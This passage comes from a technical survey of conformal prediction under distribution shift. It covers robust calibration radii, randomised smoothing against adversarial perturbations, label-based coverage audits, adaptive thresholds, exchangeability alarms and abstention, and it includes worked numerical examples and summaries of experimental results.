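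Computing scores from the data can't increase the divergence, so a limit ρ on the shift in the data also limits the shift in the scores. Now take a threshold that covers a share β of calibration cases. The smallest shift that lowers its coverage to z gives all the covered cases one weight, z/β, and all the missed cases another, (1 − z)/(1 − β). For the chi-square divergence, this shift has size (β − z)² / [2β(1 − β)]. Setting it equal to ρ gives the worst possible coverage:

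g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

The designer then finds the β at which g(β) is 90% and calibrates at that level. This β depends only on ρ and the nominal coverage, not on the network or the distribution of its scores.

| Radius ρ | Worst coverage of an ordinary 90% threshold | Calibration level that keeps 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 80.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 99.2% |

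A finite calibration set needs a small further correction. If the true shift exceeds the chosen radius, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, a threshold calibrated for ρ = 0.01 still has at least 85.7% coverage when the true divergence is 0.05.

The guarantee holds for any shift within the radius, including a joint shift in which the network makes new, confident errors, but this generality makes the sets larger. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that a single radius doesn't distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in their relation to the labels, and produces smaller sets by treating the two separately.

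### Where the radius comes from

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from variation within the calibration data, reasoning that future data may differ from the average as much as some existing groups do.

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. Along each direction, look at every slab of inputs that holds at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third, and find the one with the lowest coverage.
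3. Raise the threshold until this worst slab reaches the target coverage for most of the directions, such as 95%.

The radius is then the value of ρ that would have given the same threshold. A faster version fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs and examines only the direction in which the scores rise most.

Cauchois and colleagues call this approach well motivated but heuristic. They tested it with a ResNet-50 on newly collected versions of two image benchmarks. Ordinary sets had 88% coverage on the new CIFAR-10 images, where the nominal level was 95%, and 80% on ImageNet-V2, where it was 90%. The enlarged sets had higher coverage with every method of estimating the radius, and were not much larger. In a test on nine regression datasets, they fixed ρ at 0.01, and average coverage rose above the nominal 95% on at least five datasets where ordinary intervals had fallen short.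 But they chose 0.01 because it was roughly the median divergence of the shifts they had created, and a user would not know that value.

The estimate fails if the future change is unlike anything in the calibration data. Old scans, for example, don't show how images from a new scanner will differ. Labelled data from an earlier change would be better evidence. A fall in coverage from 90% to 80%, as on ImageNet-V2, implies a chi-square divergence of at least 0.056, and guarding against a shift of exactly that size requires calibrating at 96.3%. The designer still has to assume that the next change will be no larger than the last.

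### Small movements for all cases, large ones for a few

A chi-square limit only allows the scores seen in calibration to become more or less common. If a new camera produces scores outside the old range, the divergence is infinite. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit that allows every score to move by up to ε and a share ρ of the cases to change arbitrarily.

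The worst shift is easy to construct. It raises every score by ε, then takes a share ρ of the cases from below the threshold and moves them above it. A threshold q therefore keeps coverage of at least F(q − ε) − ρ, where F(t) is the share of calibration cases scoring at most t. For coverage of 1 − α, the threshold must be

q = (the (1 − α + ρ)-quantile of the calibration scores) + ε.

Suppose the score is the negative logarithm of the softmax value, 90% of calibration scores are at most 1.6, and 92% are at most 1.8. With ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.5, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.3, so the set includes every label with a softmax value of at least 0.10 instead of 0.20.

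When ε = 0, this reduces to the earlier total variation bound, which subtracts ρ from coverage, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) also shows. At 90% nominal coverage, no useful guarantee is possible once ρ reaches 0.10, because the changed cases could account for all the permitted misses and the sets would have to include every label.

The limit applies to scores, but a designer usually knows more about changes in the inputs. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance between inputs, moving an input by u changes its score by at most ku. For a deep network, a k that holds for every input is usually far above the typical rate of change, and Aolaritei and colleagues found that bounds based on it were loose. They instead set k to 2 by hand, so their experiments test whether this choice works in practice but don't prove that it is safe.

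Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to MNIST and ImageNet images and changed up to 5% of the test labels. Ordinary sets lost more coverage as the noise grew, while the enlarged sets kept at least 90% coverage. Sets based on the chi-square divergence also kept their coverage, but their radius had to be tuned separately for every shift, and they were much larger on MNIST. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, the best combinations of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with about seven of the 182 classes per set. The researchers needed the deployment labels to find those combinations, and they leave automatic selection to future work.

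### Why a tiny perturbation can remove the true label

An adversary can choose the most damaging change for each image. The usual limit on such an attack is a maximum Euclidean distance, r, between the original and altered images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, an attack with r = 0.125, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.002, which is less than the gap between adjacent levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

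Small changes to an input matter because their effects add up. Suppose the true label's score changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in any one of the input's 3,072 numbers. Changing one number by about 0.002 barely affects the score. An adversary who changes all 3,072 by that amount, each in the harmful direction, raises the score by about 0.69, which could take it from 0.20 to 0.89, past a threshold of 0.80. Random noise of the same total size would typically change the score by only about 0.01, because most of the effects would cancel.

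Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* with a standard attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the harmful direction without exceeding the limit. They used r = 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and r = 0.25 on ImageNet. The table shows LAC's coverage under attack at a nominal 90%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
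| Ordinary sets | 27.3% | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Smoothed scores, ordinary threshold | 86.8% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Smoothed scores, raised threshold | just above 90% | just above 90% | just above 90% |

### Smoothing the score

The last two rows use randomised smoothing, which replaces the score of an image with its average over many noisy copies. The noise clouds around two nearby images overlap heavily, so the averages can't differ by much, however abruptly the network itself behaves. If each copy adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and the original score lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

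s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + noise, y)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attack of size r can raise this score by at most r/σ, so the designer adds r/σ to the threshold. Whenever the set for the original image would have contained the true label, the enlarged set for the altered image contains it too, and coverage is at least 90% against any attack within the limit.

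With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, r/σ is 0.5. If the ordinary threshold corresponds to an average LAC score of 0.80, the raised threshold corresponds to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) + 0.5), or about 0.91. A label then enters the set when its average softmax value is at least 0.09 instead of 0.20. More noise reduces the necessary increase but makes images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2r worked well with networks trained on noisy images. These networks were less accurate on clean images, which also makes the sets larger.

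A designer who doesn't want larger sets can keep the ordinary threshold and use the same bound to calculate how low coverage could fall. This worst-case coverage is roughly the share of calibration scores that lie at least r/σ below the threshold.

### The gap in the guarantee and its repair

The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can average only a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues used 256 per image on the CIFAR benchmarks and 64 on ImageNet, and left a bound on the resulting error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showed that the guarantee doesn't hold in practice without such a bound. Bounding the error for every calibration image at once becomes impractical as the number of images grows. With 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence for each, the probability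 that all the bounds hold could be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

They instead treat the average over the sampled copies as the score itself. The calibration images and the unaltered new image get their scores in the same way, so exchangeability holds and the calibration scores need no error bound. Only the new image does, once for its original version and once for the altered one. With N copies and a failure probability of η for each bound, the allowance is

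b = √(ln(1/η) / (2N)),

and a label enters the set when its sampled average is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q̂ + b) + r/σ) + b. To allow for the two possible failures, the designer calibrates at 1 − α + 2η.

The allowance can enlarge a prediction set until it contains every label. With N = 256 and η = 0.001, b is about 0.116. If r/σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.80 then rises to about 1.09. No LAC score exceeds 1, so every label enters the set. The same happens for any threshold above about 0.64. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the repaired method returned all ten labels on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

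Yan and colleagues recovered useful sets by reshaping the scores before smoothing. They replaced each score with its rank among 500 held-out scores, then applied a steep curve that rises from about 0.02 to 0.98 as the rank goes from 89% to 91%. Most scores end up near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold admits few extra labels. The sets averaged 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and, with a tighter error bound, 59.1 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 they averaged 26.1 labels, or 18.3 when Yan and colleagues also trained the network to produce small robust sets.

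More computation shrinks the sets only slowly. Increasing the number of noisy copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average CIFAR-10 set from 2.29 labels to 1.82. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gets tighter limits by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average, but its sets also grow considerably with fewer than about 2,000 copies.

### Cheaper certificates

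The steep curve turns a score into an almost yes-or-no answer. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) makes the answer fully binary. For each label, a noisy copy of the image passes if the label's score on that copy is at most t, and the label enters the set if at least a share p of the copies pass. The designer fixes p and chooses t so that the rule accepts the true labels of enough calibration images.

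An attack can lower the pass rate from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst. With p = 0.70 and r/σ = 0.5, this lower limit is 0.51, so the robust set includes every label for which at least 51% of the copies pass. Because p is the same for all images, one calculation is enough, while earlier methods needed at least one for each calibration or test image. Yes-or-no counts also have tighter error bounds than averages of arbitrary scores. About 150 copies gave small sets on CIFAR-10, while earlier methods typically needed about 10,000. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report a larger advantage on ImageNet, which has many classes.

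*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number to one copy per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the underlying rule in a general form. It bounds the error rate averaged over images and noise, not the score of any one image, so the designer can calibrate on single noisy copies at the stricter error level

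α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For 90% coverage with r/σ = 0.5, α′ is about 0.037, so the designer calibrates at 96.3%. As with the f-divergence, the designer accounts for the radius by using a stricter quantile. The rule assumes that the system draws fresh noise for each image after the adversary has chosen the attack. An adversary who knew the noise in advance could tailor the attack to it.

The 2026 paper applies this rule to single predictions, where a certificate means that no attack within the limit can change the network's answer. For a ResNet on ImageNet with r = 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the images, using 2,000 network runs per image. The faster method certified 56% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. Its guarantee is weaker because it may certify up to 5% of all inputs even though an attack has changed their label, while the ordinary certificate holds for each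 image separately. A combined version, which used ordinary smoothing only when the faster method failed, certified 72% of the images with an average of 829 runs, under the same weaker guarantee.

Other methods don't use noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses verification software to compute limits on a network's outputs over all images within the radius r. This requires access to the network's weights, and such software usually handles only fairly small networks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can't change faster than a known rate. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the designer adds Lr to the threshold and runs the network once per image. The network must be designed with this property, so the method can't protect an arbitrary existing model.

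Sometimes the designer can remove the attacker's influence on the score. Someone attacking a computer network can pad or delay packets, but can't change every feature of the traffic without spoiling the attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes scores from features that the attack leaves unchanged. The altered input then has the same score as the original, so the ordinary threshold keeps its coverage, but the method loses any information in the discarded features.

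### Corrupted calibration data

An adversary who can reach the calibration data may try to lower the threshold, for example by relabelling difficult images with the network's top answer. If the designer can limit the number of corrupted examples to m, a simple defence is to set the threshold at the (k + m)-th smallest score instead of the k-th. Changing m scores shifts the ranking by at most m places, so this threshold is never below the k-th smallest clean score. With 1,000 examples, 90% nominal coverage and up to 20 corrupted examples, the designer uses the 921st smallest score instead of the 901st. With up to 100 corrupted examples, the required rank is 1,001, which exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite.

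This defence allows the corrupted scores to take any value. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* derives guarantees for bounded corruption of either the inputs or the labels. Accidental labelling errors usually harm coverage less, because a wrong label tends to have a higher score than the true one, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

### Attack certificates and ordinary shift

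A certificate against attacks within a small distance offers little protection when images come from a different camera or hospital. Raising each of the roughly 150,000 pixel values in an ImageNet image by one level out of 256 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, six times the limit of 0.25 in the ImageNet experiments. This change is invisible and probably harmless, but the certificate doesn't cover it, and blur or a different scanner would usually move the image much further. The proof also requires the unaltered images to be exchangeable with the calibration images.

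Sets enlarged to protect against a shift in the whole distribution protect equally poorly against an adversary. The attack on CIFAR-10 that reduced coverage from 90% to 27% changed each image only slightly, but it moved so many scores past the threshold that the chi-square divergence must have been at least 2.2. That is more than 200 times the radius used on the regression data, and a guarantee against a shift that large would require calibrating at 99.8%. Under a total variation limit, the radius would have to be at least 0.63, so every set would contain every label.

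## Using labels from deployment to audit and adjust coverage

Enlarging the sets in advance protects coverage only if the shift stays within the limit the designer assumed. Labels from deployment show when the shift exceeds that limit, even if the network is confidently wrong and its outputs give no sign of a problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, by Weijia Han and colleagues, proves that unlabelled data cannot in general replace these labels when coverage must hold for each class, and calculates how many labels are needed.

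### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Suppose a clinic's new scanner produces hazy images for 10% of patients. Another 5% of patients have clear images and a certain disease, and a threshold of 0.40 covers 90% of them. On the hazy images, the label for this disease always scores at least 0.70. If none of the patients with hazy images has the disease, 0.40 is the right threshold. If all of them have it, they make up two thirds of the patients with the disease, and the threshold must be at least 0.70.

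The images are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses no deployment labels returns the same sets. To guarantee 90% coverage, it must include the disease on at least 85% of the hazy images, since even perfect coverage on the clear ones gives only 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.85 = 90%. If none of these patients has the disease, all those extra labels are wrong. Han and colleagues prove that without deployment labels, even a rule that uses randomness cannot avoid them. More unlabelled images would give a better estimate of how many are hazy, but would not show which patients are ill.

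Returning every label would cover every class without any deployment labels, so the result concerns only sets that are also useful. The result also allows the relation between inputs and labels to change in any way. An assumption that rules out one of the two possibilities avoids the problem. Under label shift, for instance, images of the disease look the same as before, so the old class thresholds remain valid. Assuming covariate shift or a known limit on how much the data have changed can also help.

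Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can give lower coverage than not correcting at all. Han and colleagues simulated pure label shift with 10 and 60 classes. Coverage in the worst class was about 89% with class thresholds from the old data, 88–89% with a single uncorrected threshold, and 80–87% with weights designed for covariate shift.

### How many labels an audit needs

In the audit that Han and colleagues propose, the designer collects m labelled deployment examples of each of the K classes and accepts a probability δ that any class ends up with coverage below 1 − α. Then, for each class:

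1. Sort the m scores of the true label.
2. For each rank k, compute the probability that a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k. This is the chance that the k-th smallest score is too low a threshold.
3. Use the smallest k for which this chance is at most δ/(2K).
4. If no rank qualifies, set the threshold to infinity, so that the label enters every set.

For a single class, this is the stricter threshold described earlier for a clinic that wants to be 95% sure of its coverage. The chances that coverage falls short add up to at most δ/2 over K classes. The other half of δ is reserved for the chance that coverage overshoots the target by more than a set limit.

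The largest score is the safest finite threshold, and it is too low with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. A finite threshold therefore requires at least

m = ⌈log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α)⌉

labels per class. With K = 60, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, δ/2K is 0.000417. Its natural logarithm is −7.783, and that of 0.9 is −0.1054. The ratio is 73.9, so the audit needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. Ordinary calibration by class needs only nine labels per class, but each class then has its 90% only on average over calibration sets.

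Sets built with the minimum number of labels are valid but not small. With 74 labels, the threshold is the largest score, and average coverage is 74/75, or 98.7%. With 149 labels, the threshold is the fourth largest score, and average coverage is still 97.3%.

To bring every class threshold within ε of its ideal value, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

K ε⁻² log K.

The factor K appears because each class has its own threshold. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, as in most estimation problems. The logarithm comes from requiring all the thresholds to be accurate at once. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies K by 100 and the logarithm by 3, so the total number of labels grows 300-fold. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They leave open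 whether a method that chooses those numbers as labels come in could do better.

A random sample may need to be larger than the total calculated from the formula, because it contains few examples of rare classes. With 345 classes, the minimum is 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. In simulations where the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, a random sample of that size left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

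### How old class thresholds did on new data

A designer could try to avoid this expense by reusing class thresholds from the old data. Han and colleagues tested this on several real and artificial shifts. For NTU, a collection of recordings of 60 human actions, they tested on new people, new camera angles, and N-UCLA, a separate collection made with a different sensor. The other tests used images classified by CLIP. In each cell, the first figure is for a single threshold from the old data and the second is for separate class thresholds from the old data, both at 90% nominal coverage.

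| Shift | Average coverage | Weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTU, new people | 88%, 88% | 74%, 81% | 70%, 77% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| NTU, new camera angles | 92%, 93% | 83%, 90% | 80%, 88% | 4.2, 5.2 |
| NTU to N-UCLA | 50%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 84%, 82% | 56%, 71% | 39%, 67% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98%, 97% | 82%, 89% | 19%, 86% | 1.6, 3.3 |
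| Sketches to photographs | 97%, 95% | 87%, 78% | 46%, 62% | 4.9, 13.9 |

Class thresholds helped in four of the six cases. When the data shifted from sketches to photographs, they raised coverage in the worst class but lowered it across the weakest tenth of classes, and nearly tripled the set size. They had almost no effect on N-UCLA. Only five actions appear in both collections, so the worst class there is a fifth of the actions rather than one among hundreds. The N-UCLA test also used skeleton measurements instead of neural network features. The outcome could not be predicted from the old thresholds alone.

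Calibrating on a few new labels was sometimes worse than using thresholds from many old ones. For new people on NTU, thresholds from about 334 old recordings per action gave 79% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. Ordinary calibration on 19 new recordings per action gave 76%, with sets 50% larger, and it overtook the old thresholds only at about 42 new recordings per action. The full audit produced larger sets than ordinary calibration on the same labels, 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class and 2.3 times as large with 149.

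### Learning where the old model fails

Few organisations can label thousands of deployment cases. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that needs fewer labels. They keep average coverage at 90% and try to make it more even between inputs where the old model is reliable and inputs where it is not.

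The method uses half of the deployment labels to train an audit model and the other half as the calibration set. The audit model is a small classifier that predicts whether the old model's top answer is right. It can use the input, or the old model's confidence or internal features. Training it is easier than retraining the old model and requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

One version uses the audit model to correct the old model's probabilities. Suppose the old model gives "tumour" 0.99 and "healthy" 0.01, but the audit model estimates a 0.70 chance that "tumour" is correct. The corrected probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. With a LAC cut-off of 0.25, the set contains both labels instead of only "tumour". Calibration on the second half of the data guarantees average coverage, however poor the audit model is.

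Another version groups inputs by their predicted reliability and fits a threshold that gives 90% coverage in every group. The groups can overlap, and the fit uses the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. If the audit model puts some inputs in the wrong group, coverage on the truly unreliable inputs can fall short by up to

(1 + α) × (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (share of truly unreliable inputs).

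If 10% of inputs are unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the shortfall can reach 22 percentage points, so the guarantee for the unreliable group is only 68%.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the deployment images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 deployment labels, every method reached 90% coverage on average, including ordinary conformal prediction with the old model, because all used deployment data for calibration. But on images where the old model was often wrong, ordinary sets included the correct label well below 90% of the time. Retraining the model raised coverage on these images but made the sets large for easy and hard images alike. The audited versions also raised coverage on these images, and their average set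 sizes stayed close to those of ordinary sets. Results were similar on simulated data and on CIFAR-10 with strongly altered contrast.

These tests are mild because nine tenths of the deployment data were unchanged in the main experiments. The true reliability of the real images is also unknown, so Zhou and colleagues estimated it from the old model's accuracy on the 50 most similar labelled images. They say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, particularly when labels are very scarce and half of them must be used for calibration.

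### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

An audit describes the data at the time it is done, and the data may change afterward. In some applications, such as forecasting, the true outcome is known soon after each prediction, and the system can use it to correct itself. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) does this by adjusting a single number.

At time t the system calibrates at an error level α_t instead of the fixed α, so its threshold is the (1 − α_t)-quantile of past scores. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it did not. The next level is

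α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level settles only when the system misses one case in ten.

The long-run guarantee follows in three steps and requires no assumption about the data.

1. If α_t falls below 0, the threshold is infinite, the set contains every label, and the next step must be upward. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and the next step must be downward. Since no step is longer than γ, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
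2. Adding up all the steps gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses up to T).
3. The left side is bounded, so the number of misses can't stray far from Tα. Dividing by Tγ gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T. A guarantee to within one percentage point therefore takes 18,100 cases.

Most of that allowance is for too few misses. Too many misses is the more harmful error, and the same argument limits the number of misses to 0.1T + 21. But the extra misses can come all at once. After a sudden change, the system can miss 23 cases in a row before the level falls below 0, or 112 if a long easy period had first raised the level to 0.5.

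The bound also does not limit set size. Suppose the network has become so inaccurate that only an infinite threshold yields a set that includes the true label. The level then hovers around 0, and the system returns every label about nine times in ten and a set that misses the true label the rest of the time. Long-run coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the sets are useless. The bound also does not apply to each class separately.

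A larger step size shortens the run of misses. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row bring the level from 0.1 to below 0. But a larger step size also makes the sets swing between too small and too large, even when the data are stable. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size grows with the square root of the rate of change, but the user doesn't know that rate. They settled on 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels that still followed the shifts in their data.

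Their main example predicts the daily volatility of share prices with a standard statistical model, not a neural network. They examined 12 stocks and presented results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over any 500 trading days stayed within the range expected from chance alone if the true coverage were 90%.

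Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but it assumed that the user knew the size of the shift, that the data followed a particular kind of random process, and that nobody refitted the model. In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they concede that users can't reasonably expect any of these to hold, and they drop all three by tuning the step size as the data arrive. Their proof that the level stays near its ideal value still assumes that the scores are distributed smoothly enough.

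### Coverage restored with useless sets

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the pandemic as a severe test, with company records for eight tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated APS sets at 90% on part of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on records after July. Most of the models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Lee also ran a small neural network with two hidden layers. The coverage figures in the table are for the trees, averaged over 50 training runs.

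| Task | Classes | Coverage, February–July | Coverage after July | Drop for the neural network (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales group | 459 | 84% | 12% | 78 |
| Payment terms | 137 | 91% | 14% | 61 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 94% | 22% | 67 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91% | 73% | 82 |
| Plant | 35 | 92% | 81% | 27 |
| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 95% | 84% | 24 |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 96% | 87% | 42 |
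| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The ordinary passage of time doesn't explain these losses. Lee trained on data from 2018 and found that coverage fell by at most two points from the first half of 2019 to the second.

Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points, but the resulting sets for sales groups contained 74–89% of the 459 classes. Lee considers the sets usable on only one of the three tasks, shipping conditions, where they contained about 30% of the 45 classes. In practice, then, a severe shift produces something close to the useless solution that the long-run bound allows. Lee reports no adaptive results for the neural network.

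Retraining can move the true label up the model's ranking, which a new threshold cannot do, but retraining every three months gave mixed results. Coverage rose by 19 percentage points for shipping conditions and 16 for payment terms, but only from 0% to 2% for sales groups. These figures come from a single training run, and none of the increases is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

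Lee also checked whether monitoring without labels would have identified the failing tasks. Three standard tests for changes in the inputs detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one that lost no coverage, and the strength of the signal had almost no relation to how much coverage a task lost (rank correlations of at most 0.19). The entropy of the model's predictions was misleading because it fell after July on the three worst tasks, meaning the model became more confident as coverage collapsed.

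For boosted trees, coverage loss was better predicted by a measure available before deployment, the model's dependence on its single most important input. Greater dependence tended to go with greater loss, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over the eight tasks. For the neural network, the correlation was 0.43 and not significant. The network lost 61 and 78 points of coverage on two tasks without depending heavily on any one input.

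### Alarms for lost exchangeability

Someone who checks coverage every day will eventually see low coverage by chance, so an alarm rule must account for repeated checks. Conformal test martingales provide such a rule by betting against exchangeability. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

For each new labelled case, the system computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each p-value at fair odds. For example, it could multiply its money by 3 when the p-value is at most 0.1 and by 7/9 otherwise. Since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, it gains nothing on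 average while the data stay exchangeable. If the system raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however often someone checks.

A p-value of at most 0.1 roughly means that a 90% set would have missed the truth, so this bet makes money when coverage falls. If coverage drops to 70%, the money grows by about 17% per case and reaches 20 units after about 20 cases, as long as most of the comparison scores predate the change. A drop to 88% takes about 1,400 cases to detect, even with odds chosen for that drop.

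The bet loses money while nothing is wrong. After 100 such cases, typically about 0.00001 units remain, and the same drop to 70% would then take about 95 cases to detect. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) avoids this by starting a new bet at every case and combining the bets. It also spreads the money over several sets of odds, since nobody knows the size of the drop in advance. The user can either limit the probability of ever having a false alarm or accept occasional false alarms and set the average number of cases before one occurs, for example 1,000. The second option suits a system that runs for years.

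A test of exchangeability also raises an alarm for shifts that the system already corrects. *WATCH* (2025), by Drew Prinster and colleagues, addresses this with weighted p-values. If the weights for covariate shift are right, these behave like ordinary p-values when there is no shift, so the test accumulates evidence for an alarm only if something else has changed.

The nine calibration scores used earlier to explain weighting show the difference. They ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The inputs with the four highest scores had weight 3 because they were more common in deployment, and the other five had weight 1. Suppose a new input of the more common kind, also with weight 3, scores 0.85. Only one calibration score is as high, so the ordinary p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. The weighted p-value is (3 + 3)/20, or 0.3. The score is less surprising under the weighted test because the weights already account for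 inputs of this kind being more common. An alarm from the weighted test means that either the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the weights are wrong, but it doesn't show which.

### Late and missing labels

These methods work best when every label arrives before the next prediction. If labels arrive late, the adaptive method keeps using an outdated level and then overcorrects. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) attributes this overshoot to the predictions made before an update takes effect. For example, if labels arrive 50 cases late, γ is 0.005, and the network suddenly fails so badly that only sets containing every possible label cover the true one, there are 72 misses in a row, compared with 23 without the delay. Those 72 misses eventually lower the level to about −0.22, and the method gives full sets for the 500 or so cases after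 the misses, compared with about eight without the delay.

Long-run coverage still holds when labels arrive late, but with a weaker bound. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that if every label arrives within D rounds, the level can overshoot its limits by up to D times as much as it could without delays. In the example, this raises the maximum number of extra misses from 21 to 65.

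Another solution is to run several copies of the method in turn. If labels arrive 50 cases late, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) would use 50 copies, each handling every fiftieth case, so that each copy receives the label for its previous case before it predicts again. The original guarantee then holds for each copy. But each copy learns from only one case in 50, and *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that the bound on the extra set size grows with the number of copies. When storage is limited, a system may also have to discard some predictions before their labels arrive, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies which ones it should keep.

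Missing labels are more dangerous than late ones if the reason they are missing is related to the outcome. Suppose a clinic takes a biopsy only when the prediction set contains melanoma. Any melanoma the set misses then never gets a label. Coverage among the labelled melanomas is therefore 100% whatever the true figure, and neither an audit nor an alarm based on those labels can detect the misses. Similarly, if the adaptive method updates only when a label arrives, its guarantee applies only to labelled cases, because the sum in its proof includes only those cases.

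Late labels can cause the same bias. If a laboratory confirms cancers within a week but a patient counts as healthy only after a year without symptoms, the recent labels are nearly all cancers. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a betting test stays valid with late labels if the delays are unrelated to the misses and the system sets each bet before the corresponding labels arrive.

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random which cases to label. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) request labels for a random sample of recent cases and compute an upper limit on the current error rate. Random sampling makes the limit valid without assumptions about the shift, but the limit is loose when the sample is small. With 5 errors among 100 labels, the 95% upper limit at a single moment is about 10%, and a limit that must hold at every moment is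 higher.

When the limit exceeds a level set in advance, their system stops giving automatic answers and passes cases to a person while it prepares to restore an earlier model or retrain. In simulated deployments on Camelyon17 and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other images, the system almost never kept answering while its error rate was too high. Systems that only raised alarms or retrained on a fixed schedule kept answering at such error rates more often.

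## Turning sets into abstention

The controller that Lamaakal and colleagues designed stops all automatic answers when the error rate may be too high. A system can also decide case by case, answering the easy inputs and passing the hard ones to a person. Abstention means declining to answer automatically. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain, and selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers. (Papers on selective prediction call the answer rate "coverage".)

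A simple rule for using prediction sets is to answer if the set has one label and abstain otherwise. A 90% coverage guarantee does not imply that 90% of these single-label answers will be correct.

### Single-label answers at 90% coverage

Suppose a system with 90% coverage handles 1,000 inputs. It answers the 600 whose prediction sets contain exactly one label and abstains on the other 400. The true label is missing from 100 sets. If all 100 are single-label sets, only 500 of the 600 answers are correct, or 83.3%, even though the other 400 sets all contain the true label.

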